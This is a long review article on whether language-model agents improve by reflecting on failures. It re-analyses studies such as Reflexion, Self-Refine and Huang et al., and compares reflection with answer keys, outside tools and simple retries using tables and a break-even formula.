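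A better test of reflection on HotpotQA compared two agents that both had the Wikipedia passages and a record of their last failed attempt. Only one also wrote a reflection on that attempt, and it answered eight more questions out of 100 correctly.

### Programming and faulty tests

In the programming experiments, GPT-4 checked its functions against unit tests it had written itself. Its success rate rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval and from 7.5% to 15.0% on 40 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode, where it solved six problems instead of three.

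On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong programs that pass the agent's own tests. Among programs that passed those tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

Wrong programs that pass the agent's tests can explain why Reflexion failed to raise GPT-4's score on MBPP, but not why the score fell. The agent submits such a program, just as GPT-4 would have done without Reflexion. To score lower than GPT-4 alone, the agent has to replace correct programs with wrong ones, unless the drop is just chance. A possible cause is that 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the agent's tests were in fact correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval. In each such case, the agent had to explain a bug that did not exist, and may then have broken the program by trying to fix it. When MBPP was translated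 into the programming language Rust, about 16% of the programs that passed were also wrong, but the score rose from 70.9% to 75.4%.

To separate the effect of the tests from that of the reflections, Shinn and colleagues removed each in turn. They used GPT-4 on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust:

| | No written reflection | Written reflection |
|---|---|---|
| No self-written tests | 60% | 52% |
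| Self-written tests | 60% | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was already correct, so it kept making harmful edits. With tests but no reflection, it found errors but did not improve its programs. Shinn and colleagues conclude that trial-and-error debugging without reflection does not work on hard problems.

The agent solved 30 of the 50 problems in the baseline, 26 with reflection alone, 30 with tests alone and 34 with both, so each difference of 8 points is only four problems. Even if adding reflection to tests repaired four programs and broke none, which is the most favourable possibility, this would be weak evidence, because four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. The pattern fits the idea that a reflection needs reliable information about the failure, but the experiment needs repeating on more problems.

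### Where Reflexion did not help

Shinn and colleagues reported two cases in which Reflexion gave no clear gain. In one, StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, solved 26% of HumanEval problems both with and without Reflexion, averaged over eight runs that hardly differed. GPT-4 had scored 11 points higher with Reflexion on the same benchmark, so a model apparently needs a certain level of ability to benefit from the method.

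In the other case, WebShop, a ReAct agent with Reflexion worked on 100 shopping requests, and the researchers stopped after four trials because it showed no sign of improving. It did not do significantly better than ReAct alone, and its reflections were not helpful. Shinn and colleagues think the task requires more varied exploration than the agent could manage. In ALFWorld, the replies show the agent which actions are available, whereas in WebShop it has to think of a new search phrase, and the search engine may not match that phrase to the right products. Another possible reason is that a failed purchase gives the agent little information to reflect on.

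### Re-runs in puzzles and games

Later researchers have run Reflexion with newer models, often as a baseline for their own methods. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) tested it on physics puzzles and two games. In the puzzles, the agent places a red ball to set off the right chain of collisions. The games are Mastermind (guessing a hidden code from clues) and a maze. The Reflexion agent had two trials at each puzzle and three rounds of each game, and the table gives the share it solved at least once. The plain agent is ReAct with a single trial in the puzzles, and it also plays three rounds in the games.

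| Task | Model | Plain agent | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catapult puzzle | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 21% |
| Pass the Parcel puzzle | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 32% |
| Down to Earth puzzle | Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 76% |
| Down to Earth puzzle | Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 2% |
| Two Body puzzle | Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 28% |
| Two Body puzzle | Qwen2.5-3B | 7% | 8% |
| Mastermind | gpt-oss-120b | 68% | 28% |
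| Mastermind | Qwen3-8B | 37% | 43% |
| Maze | gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 52% |
| Maze | Qwen3-8B | 48% | 47% |

Reflexion beat ReAct on both puzzles with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen2.5-7B. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, Reflexion did worse than ReAct on one puzzle and about the same on the other. This fits the StarChat-beta result, in which a weak model did not improve with reflection.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the reflections. ReAct had up to 25 turns per puzzle. Chandra and colleagues give the limit for each Reflexion trial as 12 turns in one place and 25 in another, but the agent averaged only about 20 turns over both trials while failing most of the puzzles, which fits the lower limit much better. Reflexion therefore seems to have done better than ReAct with a similar total number of turns, but it also got a fresh start halfway through. Two independent attempts with an 11%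 chance each would succeed at least once 21% of the time, which matches Reflexion's score on the catapult. Two short attempts without a reflection might succeed less often, and running them would show how much the reflections helped.

In Mastermind, gpt-oss-120b did much worse with Reflexion than without it. The hidden code stayed the same for all three rounds. The plain agent kept the full transcript of earlier rounds, and its success rate rose from 10% in the first round to 65% in the third. The Reflexion agent carried over only a short written lesson, and its success rate went from 12% to 13%. The lessons presumably left out clues that the transcript preserved. Current models, unlike those of 2023, can often read the whole transcript, so replacing it with a summary may only lose information.

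### Reflection after every step

Two other studies changed the method so that the agent reflects during a trial instead of between trials. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Llama 3.3 70B) on four simple games, with and without a reflection after every step. It did not include a ReAct agent for comparison. Reflection raised the median score over three runs in seven of the sixteen combinations of model and game and lowered it in nine.

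All four models did worse with reflection in the simplest game, where the player has to find out which of two slot machines pays better. A player should settle on the better machine fairly quickly, but the reflections contained warnings against using one machine too often without exploring the other. The agent followed this bad advice and kept going back to the machine that lost money.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In one reflection, an agent correctly noted that it kept trying to break this rule, but such illegal moves remained a frequent cause of failure. With three disks, 79% of Mistral Nemo's moves were illegal without reflection and 74% with it, compared with 70% for an agent that moved at random.

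*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested ReAct and Reflexion on 250 requests that involved several household devices. It used six models: gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B and a version of Grok 4. The score, F1, combines the share of the agent's commands that were right with the share of the required commands that it gave. Reflexion scored lower than ReAct with five of the models and higher with Gemma, but the differences were at most 1.1 points, and the margin of error was about 6 points. All six models scored highest when they used neither method and answered in one go with an automatically optimised prompt. Five of them also beat both ReAct and Reflexion when they answered in one go with an ordinary prompt.

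On 25 harder tasks, such as recovering from a power failure, Reflexion scored higher than ReAct with gpt-oss-120b (47.1 against 42.3), very slightly higher with Qwen, and lower with the other four models. Most of these scores had an uncertainty of 7 to 10 points, so they do not establish which method is better. The set-up may also have caused too much reflection. In the published algorithm, a language model judges the trial after every action, and one bad verdict sets the reward to zero. Nothing resets the reward, so the agent would have to reflect after every remaining step, even if it had already corrected the mistake.

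### What a before-and-after score cannot show

An agent's total score can stay the same while its behaviour changes a lot. In the Rust experiment, GPT-4 without reflections solved 30 problems whether or not it used self-written tests. These could be the same 30 problems, or the tests could have led it to repair five programs and break five others. Reflexion's ALFWorld score cannot fall, so it doesn't show whether a later reflection would have made the agent fail a task it had already solved.

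A higher score also does not show that the feedback was right. Madaan and colleagues read the feedback and revisions side by side in 70 examples of Self-Refine on maths and code, half of them successes. In 33% of the successes, the model improved its output although the feedback was partly wrong. Of the failures, 33% came from feedback that misplaced the error, 61% from feedback that suggested an unsuitable fix, and only 6% from carrying out good feedback badly. This suggests that the models mostly followed the feedback, at least on these tasks, and that the main difficulty was writing good feedback.

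An agent can improve a lot with reflection and still do worse than random play. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, Mistral Nemo solved an easier two-disk version of the Tower of Hanoi in 2% of games without reflection and 20% with it, while an agent that chose its moves at random solved 32%.

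## Experiments that remove or supply outside feedback

Reflexion used an answer key to determine which HotpotQA questions the agent retried, so its gains there do not show how well a model can judge its own work. To find out what that judgement contributes, researchers have removed the outside signal, or supplied a better one, while keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

### Taking away the answer key

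Huang and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2023. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its prompt, for at most two rounds. In one condition, the process stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model chose whether to keep its answer without help from the key. The tests were GSM8K (school maths word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and 100 HotpotQA questions, which the models answered without looking anything up. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

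| Model | Test | First answer | With answer key | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

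Every score rose with the answer key, but after two rounds without it, every score was lower than at the start. GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers tested only without the key, lost 1.5 points on GSM8K and one point on CommonSenseQA. Llama-2 70B, an open model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K.

Some of the gains with the answer key required no reflection. Once the key has ruled out the first of a CommonSenseQA question's five options, a model that guesses among the other four has a one in four chance of being right, then a one in three chance if it misses again. Guessing would therefore fix half the errors over two rounds and raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, compared with the 89.7% it reached with written reviews.

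The wording of the request could also have caused some of the harm. The original prompt included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried three other wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, including one which said that the answer might be correct or incorrect. None of them raised a score above that of the first answer. With the best wording for each test, revision lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score by only one question out of 200.

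On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about 75% of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses the published totals to work out how many answers GPT-4 changed in each direction. GPT-4 had 191 of 200 GSM8K answers right before revision and 183 after one round without the answer key. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so it corrected between zero and nine and must have made between eight and 17 right answers wrong. With the answer key, it could not make any right answers wrong, so its rise to 195 means that it corrected exactly four.

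GPT-3.5 did far worse on CommonSenseQA. Its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round, so it must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, so a request to reconsider may push the model towards one of them.

A feedback prompt can also contain information that the first prompt left out. In the Self-Refine task of writing text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts, the original prompt did not clearly require the model to include all of them, while the feedback step listed the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues stated this requirement clearly in the first prompt, ChatGPT's first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after refinement. Running Self-Refine on these drafts lowered the coverage to 75.1%.

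### The break-even condition

A simple calculation shows why revision can hurt a good model even if it rarely breaks a right answer. Let A be the share of questions the model gets right at first, c the share of its wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of its right answers that revision breaks. After one round the model still has A(1 − b) of its right answers and has gained (1 − A)c new ones:

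A₁ = A(1 − b) + (1 − A)c

Subtracting A gives the change in accuracy:

A₁ − A = (1 − A)c − Ab

Revision therefore helps only if (1 − A)c is greater than Ab, or equivalently if

c > b × A / (1 − A)

Suppose revision breaks 5% of a model's right answers. A model that starts at 50% accuracy then improves if it fixes more than 5% of its wrong answers. That threshold rises to 15% for a model that starts at 75%, 45% at 90%, and 95% at 95%. If revision breaks more than one in nineteen right answers, or about 5.3%, a model that starts at 95% loses accuracy even if it fixes every error. Reitich derived this condition for improvement, and Liu and Meng derived it independently in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, where they use it as a rule for when to keep revising.

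Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend the calculation to repeated rounds. They build on *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, which measured how often a model keeps its right answers and fixes its wrong ones. If b and c stay the same in every round, accuracy moves towards a fixed level A*:

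A* = c / (b + c)

Aₜ = A* − (1 − b − c)ᵗ (A* − A₀)

A₀ is the accuracy of the first answers and Aₜ the accuracy after t rounds. The break-even condition holds exactly when A₀ is below A*. In this theory, the accuracy a model ends up with does not depend on its starting accuracy. If b is 5% and c is 20%, for example, A* is 80%, and accuracy moves towards 80% whether the model starts at 60% or 95%.

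An answer key sets b to zero, which makes A* 100%. Accuracy then keeps rising towards 100% however small c is, as it does for an agent that retries at random, so almost any method will look good with a key and enough rounds.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, over five rounds on eight benchmarks. They measured b and c in a single round and used these rates to predict accuracy curves, which closely matched the real ones. However, their prompt repeated the question without requesting a critique, and the model saw only the latest of its answers. A Reflexion agent also sees its earlier reflections, so its rates could change from round to round. The rates could also fall in long runs if the model fixes its easy errors first, leaving only hard ones.

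### When the model is its own checker

Revision makes correct answers wrong when the model cannot tell they are correct. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) studied this in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* using graph colouring, a puzzle in which the solver must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The puzzles can be hard to solve, but a few lines of code can check a solution.

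GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 graph-colouring puzzles, each with 10 to 17 points, in a single attempt. When it also checked its own solutions and could revise them up to fifteen times, it solved only one. It produced a correct colouring at some stage for 40 of the puzzles but never recognised one as correct. In 39 of these cases, it reported conflicts that did not exist and went on to give a wrong answer. The other counted as a success only because the correct colouring came in the final round, when no revisions remained.

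GPT-4 was reluctant to accept any answer. In a separate test, it judged 500 colourings, of which 118 were correct. It called 30 of the 500 correct, and only five of those were. ChatGPT, by contrast, approved nearly everything in the Self-Refine maths experiments. A model that judges too harshly replaces correct answers with wrong ones, whereas being too lenient leaves wrong answers in place, which makes revision pointless but fairly harmless.

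When a reliable program took over the checking, GPT-4 solved nearly 40 puzzles. The program helped by stopping the process once an answer was correct, and the content of the criticism hardly mattered. Results did not differ significantly whether the program reported only that the answer was wrong, identified the first conflict or listed every conflict. GPT-4 would have done equally well with its own criticisms, many of them false, if the program had decided when to stop. It would also have done equally well by making fifteen separate attempts at each puzzle and having the program pick out any correct one.

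### Finding an error and fixing it

A model that recognises its answer is wrong must still find the mistake. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on five kinds of task, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that people swap. For four of the tasks, human annotators with no special expertise marked the first wrong step, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly.

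The models found this much harder. GPT-4 identified the exact step, or correctly reported no mistake, in at most 53% of cases. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 stayed below 25%. Asking about each step separately helped the models find real mistakes but also made them more likely to report mistakes in reasoning that had none. Tyen and colleagues suspect this is because each additional check is another chance for a false alarm.

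The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the location of the mistake. The model rewrote that step, up to eight times, until it differed from the original, and continued from there. Depending on the task, this corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers and made at most 11% of the right ones wrong. Starting again from a random step corrected 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and made 7% to 16% of the right ones wrong.

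Tyen and colleagues conclude that models can correct their errors but have difficulty finding them. PaLM 2 tried again from the step where the error occurred, without receiving or writing an explanation of what had gone wrong. The experiment therefore shows that knowing where an error is helps, but not whether a written diagnosis does.

Even with the location, revision did not always pay. In the object-tracking task, PaLM 2 fixed 44% of wrong answers and broke 7% of right ones. The researchers calculate that these rates would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6%, but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. (The 7% stands for just three of 45 right answers, so these figures are rough.)

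### Feedback from tools

In a mid-2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself on general tasks using only its own feedback. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as questions with several answers that the model can check one at a time. Self-correction worked well when reliable outside feedback was available, and in models that had received large-scale training for it.

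Gou, Shao and colleagues tested CRITIC, a method they introduced in 2023, with and without outside tools. In the version with tools, the model checks its answer using, for example, a search engine or a code interpreter, then uses the results to critique and revise the answer. The tests covered maths problems, HotpotQA and the removal of toxic language, and the models included GPT-3 and Llama 2 70B. Kamoi and colleagues count CRITIC with tools among the successes and the version without tools, in which the model writes the critique unaided, among the negative results.

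A comparison of this kind can still overstate the benefit of revision. Kamoi and colleagues call an experiment unfair if the model could have used the same help for its first answer. If a model gets a search engine only when it revises, the gain may come from searching rather than reviewing. They consider code interpreters fairer, because a model can't easily use one until it has written a program.

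Unreliable outside help can also make results worse. In one of Reitich's experiments, two small open models attempted 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then with the other's worked solution in the prompt. With help from Llama 3.2, Mistral, the weaker model, corrected 263 answers and got ten wrong that it had gotten right alone, which raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. With help from Mistral, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 answers but got 114 wrong that it had gotten right alone, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. In another experiment, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the program, and 100 when it also had material from Mistral.

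### Feedback friction

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models correct almost all their errors when the feedback is near-perfect, as they should if poor feedback is the only obstacle. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and three Llama models. Each model had up to ten attempts at a problem and stopped at the first right answer, so accuracy could not fall. After every failure, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer and often a full solution, explained what was wrong without revealing the answer.

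The models improved quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On all nine tasks, they ended below the accuracy they would have reached by acting on all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, even the best models finished 15% to 25% below that level. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the gap was 3% to 8%. The AIME gap amounts to only a handful of questions, but the same pattern appeared in the larger tests.

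Detailed feedback helped Llama 4 Maverick on AIME, where it reached 73.3% with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. In 2023, detail had made no difference to GPT-4 on graph colouring. Perhaps the newer models were better at using detailed feedback, or perhaps a hint about the method is more useful than a list of colouring conflicts.

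Jiang and colleagues examined the problems that the two Claude versions still got wrong after ten attempts. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify the failures by cause and had people check a sample. On the four tests for which they report results, between 63% and 100% of these failures were what they call feedback resistance, where the model did not incorporate clear and accurate feedback. Most of the rest came from faults in the feedback.

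"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these cases, because a model can understand an explanation and still lack the skill to apply it. No model scored above 20% on a task that applied the rules of base-16 multiplication to ordinary numbers, and inability seems a likelier reason than resistance. Inability explains the multiple-choice results less well, because the models often returned to the same one or two options after being told they were wrong, when eliminating those options would have improved their chances.

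In Self-Refine, by contrast, bad feedback caused nearly all the failures that Madaan and colleagues examined. The two results are consistent, though the tasks and models differ. Poor feedback causes most failures, but when feedback is nearly complete, the remaining failures occur mainly because the model doesn't act on it.

Jiang and colleagues could not find the cause. A model's confidence in its first answer did not predict whether it would improve, nor did the popularity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried raised the scores, but not to the target.

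### Do newer models judge themselves better?

The negative results of 2023 and 2024 came from models that several newer generations have since replaced. Defenders of self-correction can therefore argue that newer models judge their own work better, particularly reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, offers some support for this reply. Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. An example is the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which accuracy drops when the error appears to be the model's own:

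blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after own error / accuracy after user's error)

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own, its blind spot is 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models had little or none, and some recovered from their own errors more often than from the user's.

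The models without reasoning training had the necessary knowledge, since they corrected the same error when it came from a user. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, about the same as that of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. Tsui traces the difference to training data. Typical examples in two large reasoning datasets contain dozens of words such as "wait" or "hold on" that signal a change of mind, while those in the ordinary datasets contain none.

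Planted errors probably exaggerate the problem. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes, and they may not have known the right answers to the rest.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revision with and without outside comments for a large and a small model. When faults were deliberately added to responses, the large model fixed them 86% of the time on its own and 96% with feedback, while the small model fixed them 43% and 78% of the time. On more natural data, feedback raised the large model's rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. The large model depended less on outside feedback but still did better with it.

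Both studies start with faulty responses, so they measure how often a model fixes errors but not how often it breaks right answers. A model that objected to everything could do well in both. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured both rates in 29 open-weight models, including some reasoning models, on three tests. Revision without outside information lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. This happened most often on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage (20 of 28), and less often on GSM8K (10 of 28) and Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning (9 of 26).

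Some models gained a lot. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, although revision made 19% of its right answers wrong. Its first score looks suspiciously low, since Llama-2, an older but larger model, scored 62% in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Part of the gain may come from a poor set-up for the first answer, the kind of unfair start Kamoi and colleagues warn about.

Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model from Microsoft, shows the break-even condition at work. Its rates of fixing and breaking answers, calculated from Zhang's counts, were similar on two tests, but its starting accuracy was not:

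| | GSM8K | Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 92.5% | 64.2% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 27.3% | 26.5% |
| Right answers broken | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Change in accuracy | −0.3 points | +7.3 points |

On GSM8K, the model changed only one in forty of its right answers to a wrong one, but it would have had to correct 31% of its wrong answers to keep its accuracy from falling. The result might be better with a higher length limit, since about half of its first attempts were cut off before the reasoning was complete.

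The wording of the request still matters for these later models. Zhang gave 11 of them five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with the neutral wording. More forceful requests to switch broke more additional answers than they fixed. The type of task may matter even more. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) had GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repair their own programs, and found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task.

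A more capable model's remaining errors may be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors within three rounds, while a more accurate DeepSeek model levelled off at 20% after the first. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often set the problem up wrongly or made a mistake in logic. A model can find a slip by checking its sums, but a wrong set-up requires a new approach. If this holds more widely, a more accurate model has to fix a larger share of its errors to offset the correct answers it changes to wrong ones, even though those errors are harder for it to fix alone.

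## Comparisons with simply trying again

Some of a reflecting agent's gain can come from the extra attempt alone. To find out how much the reflection adds, researchers compare the agent with a retry baseline, an agent that tries again without writing a reflection.

### What a second attempt is worth

If an agent has probability p of succeeding on each of two independent tries, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives a success rate of 1 − (1 − p)². An agent that solves half its tasks would reach 75% with one retry.

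Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes retries less useful. Suppose an agent always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the other five. Its average is also 50%, but a retry adds nothing. In general, if p varies between tasks with mean p̄ and variance Var(p), the expected success rate after two independent tries is

1 − (1 − p̄)² − Var(p)

Putting the average success rate into the simple formula therefore gives the highest success rate that independent retries could achieve. An agent that knows its first answer was wrong can still do better, because it can rule that answer out.

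### Eight kinds of second attempt

In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as maths, law and medicine. After answering incorrectly, the model saw the correct answer and wrote several texts about its mistake. A program then removed the answer letters and the wording of the answers from these texts. The model tried again with one or all of the texts in its prompt. In the bare retry, it learned only that it had been wrong. The table gives the results for GPT-4, which got 214 questions wrong at first.

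| Text in the prompt for the second attempt | Total score | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt only) | 78.6% | – |
| Notice that the answer was wrong (bare retry) | 82.7% | 19% |
| Keywords for the type of error | 83.2% | 21% |
| General advice | 84.0% | 25% |
| Step-by-step instructions | 84.9% | 29% |
| Explanation of the error | 87.6% | 42% |
| Worked solution | 92.5% | 65% |
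| All of these | 93.2% | 68% |
| All of these, with nothing blacked out | 97.1% | 86% |

The most detailed texts helped most, but they could also carry the most information from the answer key. A worked solution written with knowledge of the correct answer can lead the model to that answer even after the program has redacted it. Renze and Guven acknowledge this indirect leak. Keywords and general advice probably leak less. Out of 1,000 questions, keywords fixed only 5 more than simply retrying did, and general advice fixed only 13 more.

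Renze and Guven found that every kind of reflection improved the score significantly. But they compared each kind with the first attempt, and the agents retried only the questions they had answered wrong, so no score could fall. Their tests do not show that any kind of reflection beat retrying without reflection.

The gain from the bare retry must have come mostly from the notice that the first answer was wrong, because the models ran with random sampling turned off and the same prompt would have produced nearly the same answer. Renze and Guven suggest that the notice made the model more careful or led it to its second choice. GPT-4 fixed 19% of its errors with the bare retry, fewer than the 25% that a blind guess among four options would fix.

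The benefit of reflection also depended on the model. Llama 2 70B scored 48.1% after a bare retry and 65.5% with an explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.3% after a bare retry and between 80.4% and 82.4% with every kind of redacted reflection. It scored 97.2% when nothing was redacted, so it was able to use the text in its prompt. Perhaps the redaction, which often removed harmless text, left little of value in its reflections.

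### Trick questions and repeated failures

The trick-question experiment by Weatherhead and colleagues has no answer key that could leak into the reflections. Eight models each wrote four items in each of eight sessions, 256 in all. A valid item needed a tempting wrong answer, a single right answer, clear wording and only simple maths, and it could not be a known item from the test or a variation on one. An item failed if any of the three judging models objected on any of these points. The model then made four separate second attempts. Three used keywords, an explanation or instructions, respectively, that the model had written about the failure, and the fourth used only a request to replace the failed items.

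The rise in valid items from 23% to 44% is an average over all four kinds of second attempt, including the bare retry. Weatherhead and colleagues do not calculate how much of this rise luck could produce. As a rough estimate, the formula for two tries with p at 0.23 gives a share of about 41% after one independent retry, close to the 44% observed.

This is only a rough guide because the items were not equally difficult. When the models had to invent new items, the valid share rose from 17% to 28%, slightly less than the 31% the formula gives. When they had to find existing trick questions that were not part of the test, the share rose from 29% to 60%, well above the 49% expected from independent retries. Luck alone does not explain that gain, but a model asked to replace a failed question may simply have moved on to another one it knew, which requires no diagnosis.

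The failed second attempts also repeated the original type of failure more often than chance would predict (85.4% against 74.7%). Weatherhead and colleagues calculated the chance figure by shuffling the failure categories among the failed attempts, keeping the two versions of the task and the four kinds of second attempt separate. That figure is high because a few types of failure were very common. Failed bare retries repeated the original type of failure 88.8% of the time, and failed attempts with the three kinds of written advice did so about 84% of the time, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

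These percentages leave out the second attempts that succeeded. Across all second attempts, the models repeated their original failure roughly 61% of the time.

In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about a growing patch of lily pads. It reasoned that the riddle was widely shared but not part of the test, although it is one of the test's best-known items. On the second attempt, it defended the choice and submitted the riddle again, misapplying the rule against copying in the same way.

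Explanations did slightly better than the other kinds of second attempt, but the difference was not statistically reliable in six of the eight models. Reasoning models gained no more than the others in either of the paper's two sets of results. In its test of this question, they gained 4 percentage points on average and the others gained 11. These figures are hard to reconcile with its table of results for each model, in which both groups gained about 22 points.

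The grading adds further uncertainty. On a sample of 20% of the items, the human and model graders agreed with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two human graders agreed about equally well (0.55) before they discussed their differences. Grading errors could also exaggerate repetition, because a judge that consistently mistakes original items for copies will count a good replacement as the same failure again.

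### Fresh attempts at writing programs

An agent writing code can start afresh after a failure and keep whichever attempt passes the tests. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared this approach with self-repair, in which a model explains why a program failed and tries to fix it. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, self-repair did not always beat the same number of fresh attempts, particularly when that number was small.

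*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested the parts of self-repair separately. It gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model, up to eight retries at each of 378 short Python tasks. Some retries used the original prompt alone. Others added the failed program and one of three kinds of feedback: only a notice that the program was wrong, the test results, or the test results with an instruction to diagnose the failure first. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

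| Model size (parameters) | No retries | Fresh attempts | Failure notice | Test results | Test results and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Whether test results appear to help the smallest model depends on the baseline. When given them, it scored 12.2 points higher than with no retries but 6.1 points lower than with fresh attempts. At every model size, providing test results gave no measurable improvement over only telling the model that it had failed.

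Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program makes small edits to it instead of trying another approach. Between 33% and 68% of these retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Reflection reduced the copying somewhat but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as fresh attempts. The harm from seeing the failed program shrank as the models' first attempts improved, so it may be small or absent in much stronger models.

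*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each had to write programs that solve large planning problems, such as where to place warehouses, by a prescribed method. Of the 972 first attempts, 119 failed. One retry with reflection fixed 94 of these, while one fresh attempt fixed 67. After up to ten attempts, the totals were 117 and 110, so reflection mainly sped up recovery.

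This is the clearest advantage for reflection among these comparisons, but the reflecting agent also received its previous program and the evaluator's comments, which the fresh attempts did not. Cheng and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of the old program from that of the comments and the written advice.

Much of reflection's advantage came from Claude Sonnet 5 correcting one kind of mistake. The model often labelled a solution optimal without proving it, which the task forbade. It usually fixed this on the next attempt when a judge pointed it out, but tended to repeat it when starting afresh. If programs with this mistake had counted as correct, reflection's lead after one retry would have fallen from 27 problems to 8.

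Specific feedback also helped. The next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases when the judge had named a defect in the method, and in 25 of 64 when the judge had said only that the solution was not good enough.

### Agents with the same number of trials

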